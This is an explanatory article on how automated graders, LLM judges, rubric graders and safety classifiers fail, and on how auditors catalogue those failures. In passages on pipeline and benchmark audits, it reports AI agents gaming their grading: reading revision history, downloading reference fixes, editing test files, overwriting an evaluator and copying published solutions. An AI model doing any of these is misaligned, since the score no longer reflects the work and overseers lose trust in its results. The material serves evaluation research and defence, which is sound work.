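# Listing the ways automated graders and AI evaluators fail

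## What automated graders do and what counts as a failure

An automated grader is a program or model that scores the output of another AI system. Developers rely on graders because training and testing a language model requires far more verdicts than people have time to give. Many of the mistakes graders make recur. For example, a checker that rejects one correct answer because of a stray full stop will probably reject the next one too. A failure mode is a recurring kind of wrong verdict, described precisely enough that two people would sort the same cases into it. Auditors who want to know how far to trust a grader start by listing its failure modes.

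### The kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response, tidies the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. Equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" should count as the same, but often they don't. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four widely used checker configurations and found expressions that a checker accepted alone but rejected when followed by a full stop.

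A test suite grades a program by running it on inputs with known outputs and passing it if the outputs match. A sorting function that crashes only on an empty list will pass any suite that doesn't test that case.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models with reinforcement learning, calls both kinds rule-based and recommends them wherever a task allows, because they cost almost nothing to run and return the same score every time. Most open-ended tasks do not allow them, since no program can check whether a reply is helpful.

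For those tasks, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess outputs. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), sorts judges by what they assess (one output, a pair or a longer list) and what they return (a score, a ranking or a selection). Choosing the better of two summaries, for example, is a pairwise judgment.

A rubric grader uses a list of weighted criteria that someone writes for each prompt, and a language model answers yes or no to each. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of the good features present to the weights of the bad features absent, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric has two good features, naming the main side effect (weight 3) and saying when to see a doctor (2), and one bad feature,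 recommending an unsafe dose (5). An answer that names the side effect and avoids the unsafe dose, but doesn't say when to see a doctor, scores (3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8.

Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs instead of giving it written criteria. The model then gives any new output a number, for example 2.1 for a courteous reply to a complaint and 0.4 for a curt one.

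Safety classifiers label a conversation safe or unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that read a user's message together with the reply from Claude, Anthropic's model, and flag exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### What hangs on the verdict

In training, the grader's score is the reward. The model being trained (the policy) produces several responses to a prompt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A checker that rejects a correct answer therefore penalises the policy for being right. Xin points out that the same checkers also turn free text into the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks. One defect can therefore distort both a model's training and the score its developer publishes.

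Safety tests also depend on graders, though less visibly. To test their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model then graded the attempts with a rubric. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer did. The number of breaches found in such a test therefore depends partly on the rubric and the grading model.

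In live filtering, the verdict takes effect immediately. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it set classifiers to send queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. It acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average for all triggers, justified or not, at under 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer got a downgrade after asking the new model "What is protein?", though the question later went through normally.

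### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing an output that should have failed, such as marking a wrong answer right or a harmful reply safe. A false rejection is failing or flagging an output that should have passed.

Most papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms swap meanings between work on correctness and work on safety. The positive label means "correct" in the first field and usually means "harmful" in the second. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, give harmful exchanges the label 1.

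| | Positive label | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on correctness | The answer is right | Wrong answer passed (false acceptance) | Right answer failed (false rejection) |
| Work on safety | The content is harmful | Harmless content flagged (false rejection) | Harmful content missed (false acceptance) |

In a paper on mathematics, a low false-positive rate therefore means that the grader accepted few of the bad outputs, but in a paper on safety filters it does not measure how much harm the filter missed.

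A grader's error rate also depends on the denominator. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calculates the incorrect outputs a grader accepted as a share of all incorrect outputs, and the correct outputs it rejected as a share of all correct outputs, so each rate describes one kind of output regardless of the mix in the sample.

Some kinds of grader tend to reject correct answers, while others tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Test suites usually err by accepting wrong solutions, but in one audit, tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the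 reference solution.

A grader can also return no verdict, a third outcome that many tallies leave out. One of the checkers in Xin's audit returned a verdict on 87.3% of the correct answers it was meant to handle, and all of those verdicts were right. On the rest, it failed to produce a result. If an auditor counts crashes as rejections, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer will get a perfect score for catching errors.

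### Wrong verdicts and badly written criteria

Grading can fail even when the grader applies every criterion correctly, because the rubric itself can be badly written. Under the medical rubric above, an empty answer earns 5 of the 10 points because it recommends no unsafe dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues separate wrong verdicts by the grader from gaps in the rubrics. A panel of three strong models applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the grader used in training. They counted a verdict as wrong when the training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Typically, the criterion had two requirements and the grader credited a response that met only one. They then asked strong judges to compare responses without any rubric. Even with the better of their two training graders, rubric-based judges preferred the trained model and rubric-free judges preferred the untrained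 one, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and the rubrics did not adequately cover those three qualities.

A formal proof checker can fail in the same way. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. A stronger grader reduces wrong verdicts but does not fix a bad criterion.

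To count a grader's wrong verdicts, auditors need a reference judgment, which is the verdict they treat as correct. Xin gets one by rewriting a correct answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so the rewritten answer must also be correct. In other cases the reference can be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The reference can also depend on what the grader is supposed to reward. For example, accepting a right answer reached through a flawed argument is a false acceptance if a mathematics grader should reward valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

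### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random when its probability depends only on whether the output is actually correct. Flipping one in ten verdicts at random would produce errors of this kind. Systematic errors also depend on some other feature of the question or output. The ones they built into a grader included accepting any response that contains a chosen word, accepting a number close enough to the true one, and rejecting correct answers in a common output format.

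The distinction between systematic and random grader errors matters in training because only systematic errors depend on features that a policy can learn to produce or avoid. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds systematic errors in a test suite already in use, where false acceptances persist on particular tasks.

Running a grader repeatedly on the same input does not expose a systematic error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran LLM judges several times on the same pairs of answers, and also with the answers in reverse order. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was among the most repeatable judges, agreeing with itself almost perfectly from run to run (a reliability above 0.95). But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge unaffected by order would do so 50% of the time.

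The entries in a list of failure modes are systematic errors. Purely random errors have no pattern to describe, so one can record only their rate.

### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose that a safety classifier reads 1,000 answers, of which 40 are harmful. It catches 32 of those and wrongly flags 48 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 32 | 8 | 40 |
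| Safe | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right on 944 of the 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 94.4%. Yet 48 of its 80 flags (60%) are wrong, and it misses 8 of the 40 harmful answers (20%). A program that flagged nothing would be more accurate, with 960 right. This happens because the base rate of harmful answers is low. Safe answers dominate the total, and even a false-rejection rate of 5% (48 of 960) produces more flags than the harmful answers do.

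The share of a monitor's flags that are wrong grows as harm gets rarer. In October 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reported on a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. According to the article, the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If that 1% is the share of harmless conversations flagged, and if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), about 93% of the monitor's flags would be wrong. That may be tolerable for this monitor because it passes conversations on for review and blocks nothing. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

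Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. For the invented classifier, pₑ is 0.886 and κ is about 0.51. Norman and colleagues found large gaps between raw agreement and kappa for all 21 judges they tested. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

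Kappa, however, is a single number and doesn't show which 8 harmful answers got through. They might be scattered, or they might all be in one language, which would let anyone writing in that language get harmful answers past the grader. The table would look the same either way. Xin's audit describes a checker whose errors were concentrated like this. It accepted 16.0% of answers that were wrong by exactly one, rejecting all of them when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepting all of them from 10,000 upwards. The 16.0% is the share of test questions with true answers of 10,000 or more, and a different set of questions could have given any figure from 0 to 100%.

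### From a weakness to a consequence

The same checker illustrates the causal chain that a good list entry records. It had a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounding but wrong for whole numbers. This is a functional insufficiency, a term from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 for a weakness in specification or performance that exists although nothing has broken. The insufficiency does no harm on most questions. It produces a wrong verdict only when combined with a triggering condition, here a reference answer of 10,000 or more and a response that narrowly misses it. For example, the checker accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

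The effect of this false acceptance depends on the scenario, meaning the situation in which someone uses the verdict. On a benchmark, it inflates a score. In training, it rewards a policy for miscounting, and errors of this sort can stall or ruin a run. It never occurs in a set of primary-school sums with small answers. Readers can reproduce the failure and decide whether it matters to them if the entry names the tolerance, the threshold and the use, rather than just "numeric errors".

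### What a list is for

Sorting failures by kind is most immediately useful for repairing the grader. According to an earlier published figure, a standard checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, which the publisher attributed to the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. When Xin sorted the failures of one configuration by kind, 93.0% came from spaces and punctuation, which are mostly trivial to fix. The overall rate also doesn't show whether a checker crashed or rejected the answer, and these problems need different fixes.

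A list of failures also helps testers choose cases. Each triggering condition suggests test cases that a random sample might hardly contain, such as wrong answers on either side of 10,000. If the grader makes no errors on them, testers know which conditions that result covers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports zero false acceptances for its own strict grader and notes that this applies to the cases generated, not to all possible outputs.

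Readers need a list of grader failures to interpret a benchmark score. Xin found that two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs tested, so a reported accuracy means little without the grader's configuration. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers publish the grader's version and settings, along with its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

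Safety claims depend most heavily on graders. Cunningham and colleagues reported that, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on their final system drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's, and that the system flags only 0.05% of live traffic. False rejections therefore cannot exceed 0.05% of traffic, but the flag rate does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system misses. The claim about attacks is only as reliable as the rubric grader's ability to recognise detailed answers. If the grader under-credits answers in some unusual form, a successful attack in that form would have been recorded as a failure. An outside reviewer would check for that possibility in a list of the grader's known false rejections and false acceptances.

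## Collecting known failures from error logs, published lists and audits

A list of grader failures usually starts with known failures, which auditors find in logs of a grader's past verdicts, lists published by other teams, and audits of the whole pipeline that turns an output into a score. Logs most closely reflect how a team uses its grader, but they record verdicts without causes, and working out the causes takes several steps.

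### From a log of verdicts to a list of causes

Auditors draw a sample of the grader's verdicts and get a reference judgment for each. They keep the cases where the verdict differs from the reference, write a sentence on why the grader went wrong each time, and group the sentences that give the same reason. Then at least two coders sort the cases into the groups without seeing each other's work. If the coders often choose different groups, the descriptions are too vague to count as failure modes.

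The easiest sample to collect is the set of outputs that a grader flagged, but it leaves out every false acceptance. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of problem, such as unearned praise or a truncated reply, and analysts review what it flags. A second model re-examined all 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations and did not confirm the problem in 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong, but in a separate check on 2,482 synthetic test cases, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags were genuine. An auditor working from the judges' flags would therefore find many false rejections.

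MagicSchool's team then changed the rubrics, the models and the number of repeated runs. On the same test cases, the judges now raised 88 flags, of which 43 were genuine. The original judges had therefore probably passed at least 19 real failures. Nobody could have found these by reading flags, so auditors also need to sample passed outputs. Where real failures are rare, a random sample of passes will contain very few, so it helps to add outputs with known faults. The team assembled 570 synthetic outputs, each with an unmistakable fault. Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73.3% and 100% of the faults they were meant to catch.

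The log should also record which version of the grader gave each verdict, because failures collected before an upgrade may not apply to the current grader. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one MagicSchool judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, entirely because of the change in measurement.

A useful description of a failure names the mechanism and leaves out the subject matter. "Credited an answer that gave the drug but not the dose" suggests a repair and can be grouped with a physics error that has the same cause, whereas "wrong on a cardiology question" only groups errors by topic. Rohlfs and colleagues traced many false flags to rubrics that listed faults as bullet points, because a judge could fail a response on any one of them. They rewrote the rubrics for 11 of the 21 judges so that each judge assesses the response as a whole.

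### Wrongly credited criteria in rubric grading

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied this procedure to rubric graders during training. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, running each domain once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they tested the model on 300 held-out prompts per domain. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses.

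To track wrong credits over time, they defined an exploitation rate. It covers only criteria that the training grader credits at the current test and did not credit at the previous one, and it measures what share of them the whole panel rejects, weighted by their importance in the rubric:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. If a policy gains new credit for three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 5, and the panel rejects only the last, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. Counting only new credits separates what the policy is currently learning from what it could already do.

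Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for things the panel agreed were missing. The training grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Under the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak medical grader. Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, support the panel's view. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

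To find the causes, the team gave GPT-5.4 the rubric, the training grader's explanation for each wrong credit and the panel's explanations for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on the structural reason for each failure, and the team clustered the sentences. The 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs fell into three failure modes, each with two sub-modes. The examples in the table are invented. The shares for incomplete enumeration and concept substitution were calculated by subtraction.

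| Mode | Sub-mode | Share | Example of a wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound (36.0%) | Missing conjunct | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the response gives only the drug |
| | Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | The criterion asks for four warning signs, and the response gives three |
| Implicit-as-explicit (34.6%) | Inferred content | 17.9% | The criterion asks for a statement that the illness is contagious, and the response only advises staying at home |
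| | Missing supporting element | 16.6% | The criterion asks why aspirin is unsafe for children, and the response says only that it is unsafe |
| Imprecise verification (29.4%) | Topical alignment | 21.1% | The criterion asks for a blood-pressure threshold, and the response discusses blood pressure in general |
| | Concept substitution | 8.3% | The criterion asks about type 1 diabetes, and the response covers type 2 |

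Some of these sub-modes are hard to tell apart. If a criterion requires a claim and the reason for it, and the response gives only the claim, the error could be coded as a missing conjunct or a missing supporting element. The share of errors in each of those sub-modes depends on how the coder settles such cases.

The weak grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of failure modes was nearly the same for both and barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the modes reflect limits of rubric grading rather than weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but both graders are OpenAI models that worked from the same instructions, and a single model described all the failures, so some of the uniformity may come from the method. If the result holds for other graders, a team could reuse the names of the modes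 but would have to measure how often each occurs with its own grader.

### What a panel of models cannot reveal

A unanimous panel can expose only the errors that it does not share with the training grader. If all three members also credit content that a response merely implies, the case never reaches the list. LLM judges' errors are often correlated, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they cannot rule out shared errors in their panel. They describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a case out of the count. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel almost never unanimously rejects a criterion that the response meets. Measured against human experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to credited and rejected criteria. These scores were within the range of agreement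 between human graders, but they leave room for the panel to credit criteria wrongly and to reject them wrongly.

The taxonomy also covers only false acceptances, because the team collected only criteria that were wrongly credited. Before training, the team compared candidate graders with the panel's majority vote on responses to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%.

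Omissions in the rubric need a separate check, such as the rubric-free comparison described earlier. Sorting the rubric items by what they ask for takes less work and lets an auditor spot an imbalance before training starts. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 items, criteria that reward a response for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise a fault or require the grader to verify a fact held 8.6%. This imbalance arises because it is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the criteria that reward content, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those that penalise faults or require verification, down from 51.6%.

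### Sorting safety errors with a fixed codebook

Other auditors write the categories first and then sort the errors into them. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, did this at Microsoft with human labels as the reference. Annotators rated 1,250 model responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and marked 146 of the resulting 5,000 items as harmful. GPT-5 then graded the same responses using a rubric based on Microsoft's public content-safety definitions. Its accuracy was about 93%. It flagged 233 safe items, which made up 77% of its flags, and missed 76 items that were harmful, just over half of the harmful ones. In 20 more cases it detected the harm but got the severity wrong.

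Two language models independently assigned each of the 329 errors to one of seven patterns in a codebook, and a third decided the cases where their labels differed. The count for category overlap comes from subtraction.

| Pattern | Errors | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed | Wrong severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational or explanatory framing | 155 | 89 | 63 | 3 |
| Safe text containing alarming words | 143 | 143 | 0 | 0 |
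| Ambiguous severity boundary | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Safety language masking harmful content | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Overlap between harm categories | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful passage lost in a long safe response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The two coders, both language models, agreed on 81.2% of the errors, with a kappa of 0.686. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on about 40% by chance, which is high for seven categories because two patterns account for 91% of the errors. The agreement is respectable and shows that models can apply the codebook consistently, but people might sort the cases differently. Hu and colleagues treat the patterns as descriptions and do not claim that they caused the errors.

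The table is much more useful if it records the direction of each error. Educational framing accompanied 89 false rejections and 63 false acceptances, so an instruction to be lenient with educational text would probably reduce the first number and increase the second. Educational framing also doesn't determine whether a text is harmful. For example, annotators rated one factual account of how a thumbscrew injures its victim as moderately violent. The 143 errors involving alarming words are all in the same direction and look easier to fix.

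Length may still contribute to the errors even though its row is empty. Errors tended to occur in longer responses, but the coders could choose only one main pattern for each, and they found framing the more specific explanation. A fixed codebook can also hide a new cause inside a broad category such as "educational or explanatory", which covers medical, historical, fictional, analytical and condemnatory text. One remedy is to describe the cases in the largest category afresh, as in the Scale AI study. The counts do not estimate how often these errors occur in ordinary use, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity.

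### Finding failures by their place in the pipeline

Both studies begin with a grader reading a response, but a wrong score can have other sources, such as a faulty answer key or a file that the policy should not be able to open. Gupta and Joshi sort errors by where they enter the training loop, and identify four such points.

1. The reference labels may be wrong or incomplete. Studies in their survey found faulty reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and wrong labels on about 20% of PRM800K, a set of graded steps in mathematical reasoning.
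2. The program that extracts the answer, or the checker's configuration, may be at fault. Extraction alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.
3. The checker, test suite or judge may itself give wrong verdicts. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.
4. The policy may have access that lets it alter the grader or its surroundings. In one experiment, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts, while genuinely solving 1.2% of the problems.

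An auditor can check these points before the grader gives any verdicts. They also help separate the repairs, since using a better judge will not fix errors in the answer key.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list for one setting. The team built a system at Huawei for training coding agents, which are models that edit software and run commands over many steps. A test suite grades the finished code. During development, the team found six ways the score stopped reflecting whether the agent had done the task.

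| Failure mode | Source | Incidence before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the code's revision history | Agent | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | Agent | 1.9% | Restrict network access |
| Agent edits the test files | Agent | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Grader applies the reference fix | Environment | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
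| Grader needs network access | Environment | Not quantified | Package everything that grading requires |
| Code is incompletely built | Environment | Not quantified | Report a setup failure instead of a score of zero |

Failures in the grading environment are easy to overlook because the agent does nothing suspicious. If the grader installs the reference fix before running the tests, it tests that fix instead of the agent's work, and a log of verdicts shows only a pass. An incomplete build can cause a correct solution to score zero. Two of the modes have no figures, but that does not mean they are rare.

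### Auditing traces of past runs

When an agent takes a shortcut, an auditor has to establish whether it actually affected the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built an audit called HackDetect that looks for this in the saved record of a run. It sorts shortcuts into five types of exposure, according to what the benchmark left within reach:

- Answer source: the agent can find a published solution.
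- Hidden state: the agent can read files or tests that should be out of reach.
- Generation mechanism: the agent can predict how the benchmark creates its tasks.
- Interaction feedback: responses during the run reveal the target.
- Evaluation pipeline: the scoring procedure gives credit for invalid work.

HackDetect counts a run as misleading only when the record links an exposure to credit that the agent did not earn through its ability. Opening a hidden file without using it is therefore not enough. A run in which an empty submission receives full marks is misleading even though the agent exploited nothing, because the scoring procedure is at fault.

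HackDetect uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to make these judgments, so it is itself a grader that makes errors. On 53 hand-labelled runs, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a solution, and it wrongly flagged 2 others. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall was 0.76, so its counts of copied answers are probably too low.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Rates on the other benchmarks ranged from zero to 66.7%. These rates are not all comparable, because for five benchmarks the team audited only runs that already looked suspicious. In the five cases where the team could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the scores differed by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

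### Auditing a benchmark before anyone uses it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, inspect the benchmark itself, so they do not have to wait for an agent to find a flaw. They reviewed past cases of reward hacking, in which a model gains score without doing the intended task, and derived eight classes of flaw:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
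- The answers are available inside the test.
- The grader executes material that the agent controls.
- Text in a response can manipulate an LLM judge.
- The grader matches strings too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent can influence.
- The agent has more permissions than the task requires.

They used these classes to write a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Most are about the design, such as isolation and input handling. The last group is about whether the designers have attacked the benchmark themselves before releasing it.

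Checking each new benchmark by hand takes time, so the team automated the checklist in a system called BenchJack. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, then scans it for the eight kinds of flaw, and finally tries to build a working exploit. The last step matters because a flaw may be harmless in practice. Internet access, for instance, helps a cheating agent only if it can find something useful online. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

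After a second coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits rarely worked. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of patching and re-auditing brought the share below 10%. On two of them, BenchJack found no remaining exploits, though another attacker might. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that a small patch cannot fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

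### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks for a simpler fault, tests that grade honest work incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with test suites that grade a model's proposed fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, explains why the company stopped relying on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

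OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that the sample contained 138 problems. Tests for 35.5% of the problems required particular function names that the task description didn't mention, and tests for 18.8% checked unrelated features. The audit also found that models could reproduce some of the published fixes exactly, a sign that those fixes were in their training data.

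The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which were ones that models kept failing. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Choosing problems this way was efficient for finding false rejections, because a test that no correct solution can pass will produce repeated failures. False acceptances would be among the problems that models appeared to solve, so the audit was poorly suited to finding them.

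OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement benchmark but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit covered the 731 public tasks and found four kinds of problem, including overly strict tests. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that the faults distort both successes and failures.

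The 59.4% figure is a share of problems that OpenAI selected for repeated failure, while the 30% figure is an estimate for a whole public set, so the drop does not show an improvement. Based on these audits, the replacement may have been worse. Such errors affect more than leaderboards, because OpenAI also uses coding evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release.

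### What logs, borrowed lists and pipeline audits miss

Three teams have audited SWE-bench Pro, and each found a different problem. OpenAI found broken tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the grader was poorly isolated from the agent and relied on results the agent could change, so an agent could get a near-perfect score without doing any real work. Shao and colleagues read 130 suspicious runs and found 14 in which exposed answers or hidden files had inflated the score. BenchJack looks for ways to gain points, so it misses tests whose only flaw is being too strict. A search through past runs cannot find an exploit that no agent has used yet.

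Verdict logs have the same limitation, and they also go out of date as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A list compiled at the start of training could therefore miss failures that become common by the end. Teams that train on a grader's scores need to sample its verdicts again as the policy improves.

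Published lists are the quickest to obtain. Besides the taxonomies above, they include catalogues of judge biases such as CALM and JudgeBiasBench. But a published list reflects the graders and errors that its compilers chose to study. Scale AI's three modes, for example, would not prepare the developer of a safety classifier for 143 false alarms triggered by alarming words. Papers can also misreport the sources they cite. Wang and colleagues say the SWE-bench Verified audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported tests that reject correct solutions. A team relying on Wang and colleagues' account would tighten tests that were already too strict. Auditors should trace each listed failure to its original source and then try to reproduce it on their own grader.

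Pipeline audits can find a flaw before it does any damage, but their categories mostly come from past incidents. Du and colleagues warn that their defences cover the failures they observed and may not stop other strategies. The categories also cover security problems more than ordinary misreading. BenchJack has only one class specific to LLM judges, and it covers responses written to manipulate them. But a judge can wrongly credit an answer that names a drug without its dose, even when nobody has manipulated it and its environment is secure. Auditors find that kind of error by comparing verdicts with reference judgments.

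## Deriving failures from scenarios and triggering conditions

Error logs and published lists contain failures that someone has already seen. A team with a new grader has no such record, so it has to work out from the grader's design and intended use where wrong verdicts are likely. Engineers of automated cars have the same problem, since they can't wait for crashes to find out which road conditions cause sensor errors. Two of their methods, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also suit graders, although neither guarantees a complete list.

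### Harm with nothing broken

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed control unit. But a driver-assistance system can cause a crash even when its sensors, software and brakes work as designed, because the designers overlooked a situation or a sensor's range was too short. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

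*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes two kinds of insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as missing instructions for an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a radar's short range. Graders have both kinds, since a rubric may not mention unsafe advice, and a language model may misread a table even when its instructions are clear.

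Conrad and Schildbach illustrate the causal chain with a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its radar's field of view is too narrow for curves. This does no harm on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead late, so the car brakes too late and hits it from behind.

- Functional insufficiency: the radar's field of view is too narrow for curves.
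- Triggering condition: a slower vehicle is ahead in the lane on a curved road.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car brakes late.
- Harm: the car runs into the vehicle ahead.

The triggering condition is a slow vehicle on a curve. Neither part is dangerous alone, because the radar can detect a slow vehicle on a straight road, and an empty curve has no vehicle to hit.

Late braking does not always end in a crash, because the vehicle ahead might accelerate or change lanes (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023, *STEAM & MoSAFE*).

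A single error may also be harmless. If an object detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the car can compensate by braking harder a moment later, but if the detector keeps missing the obstacle, the car may hit it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle during the approach. Similarly, one false acceptance during training barely changes a policy, but thousands of the same kind can teach it a habit, so an entry for a training grader should record how often the triggering condition occurs.

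### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table below applies these areas to a hypothetical grader that checks whether an answer states a drug's maximum dose.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Testers have seen the grader reject answers that give the limit in tablets | Testers have confirmed that it accepts answers that give the limit in grams |
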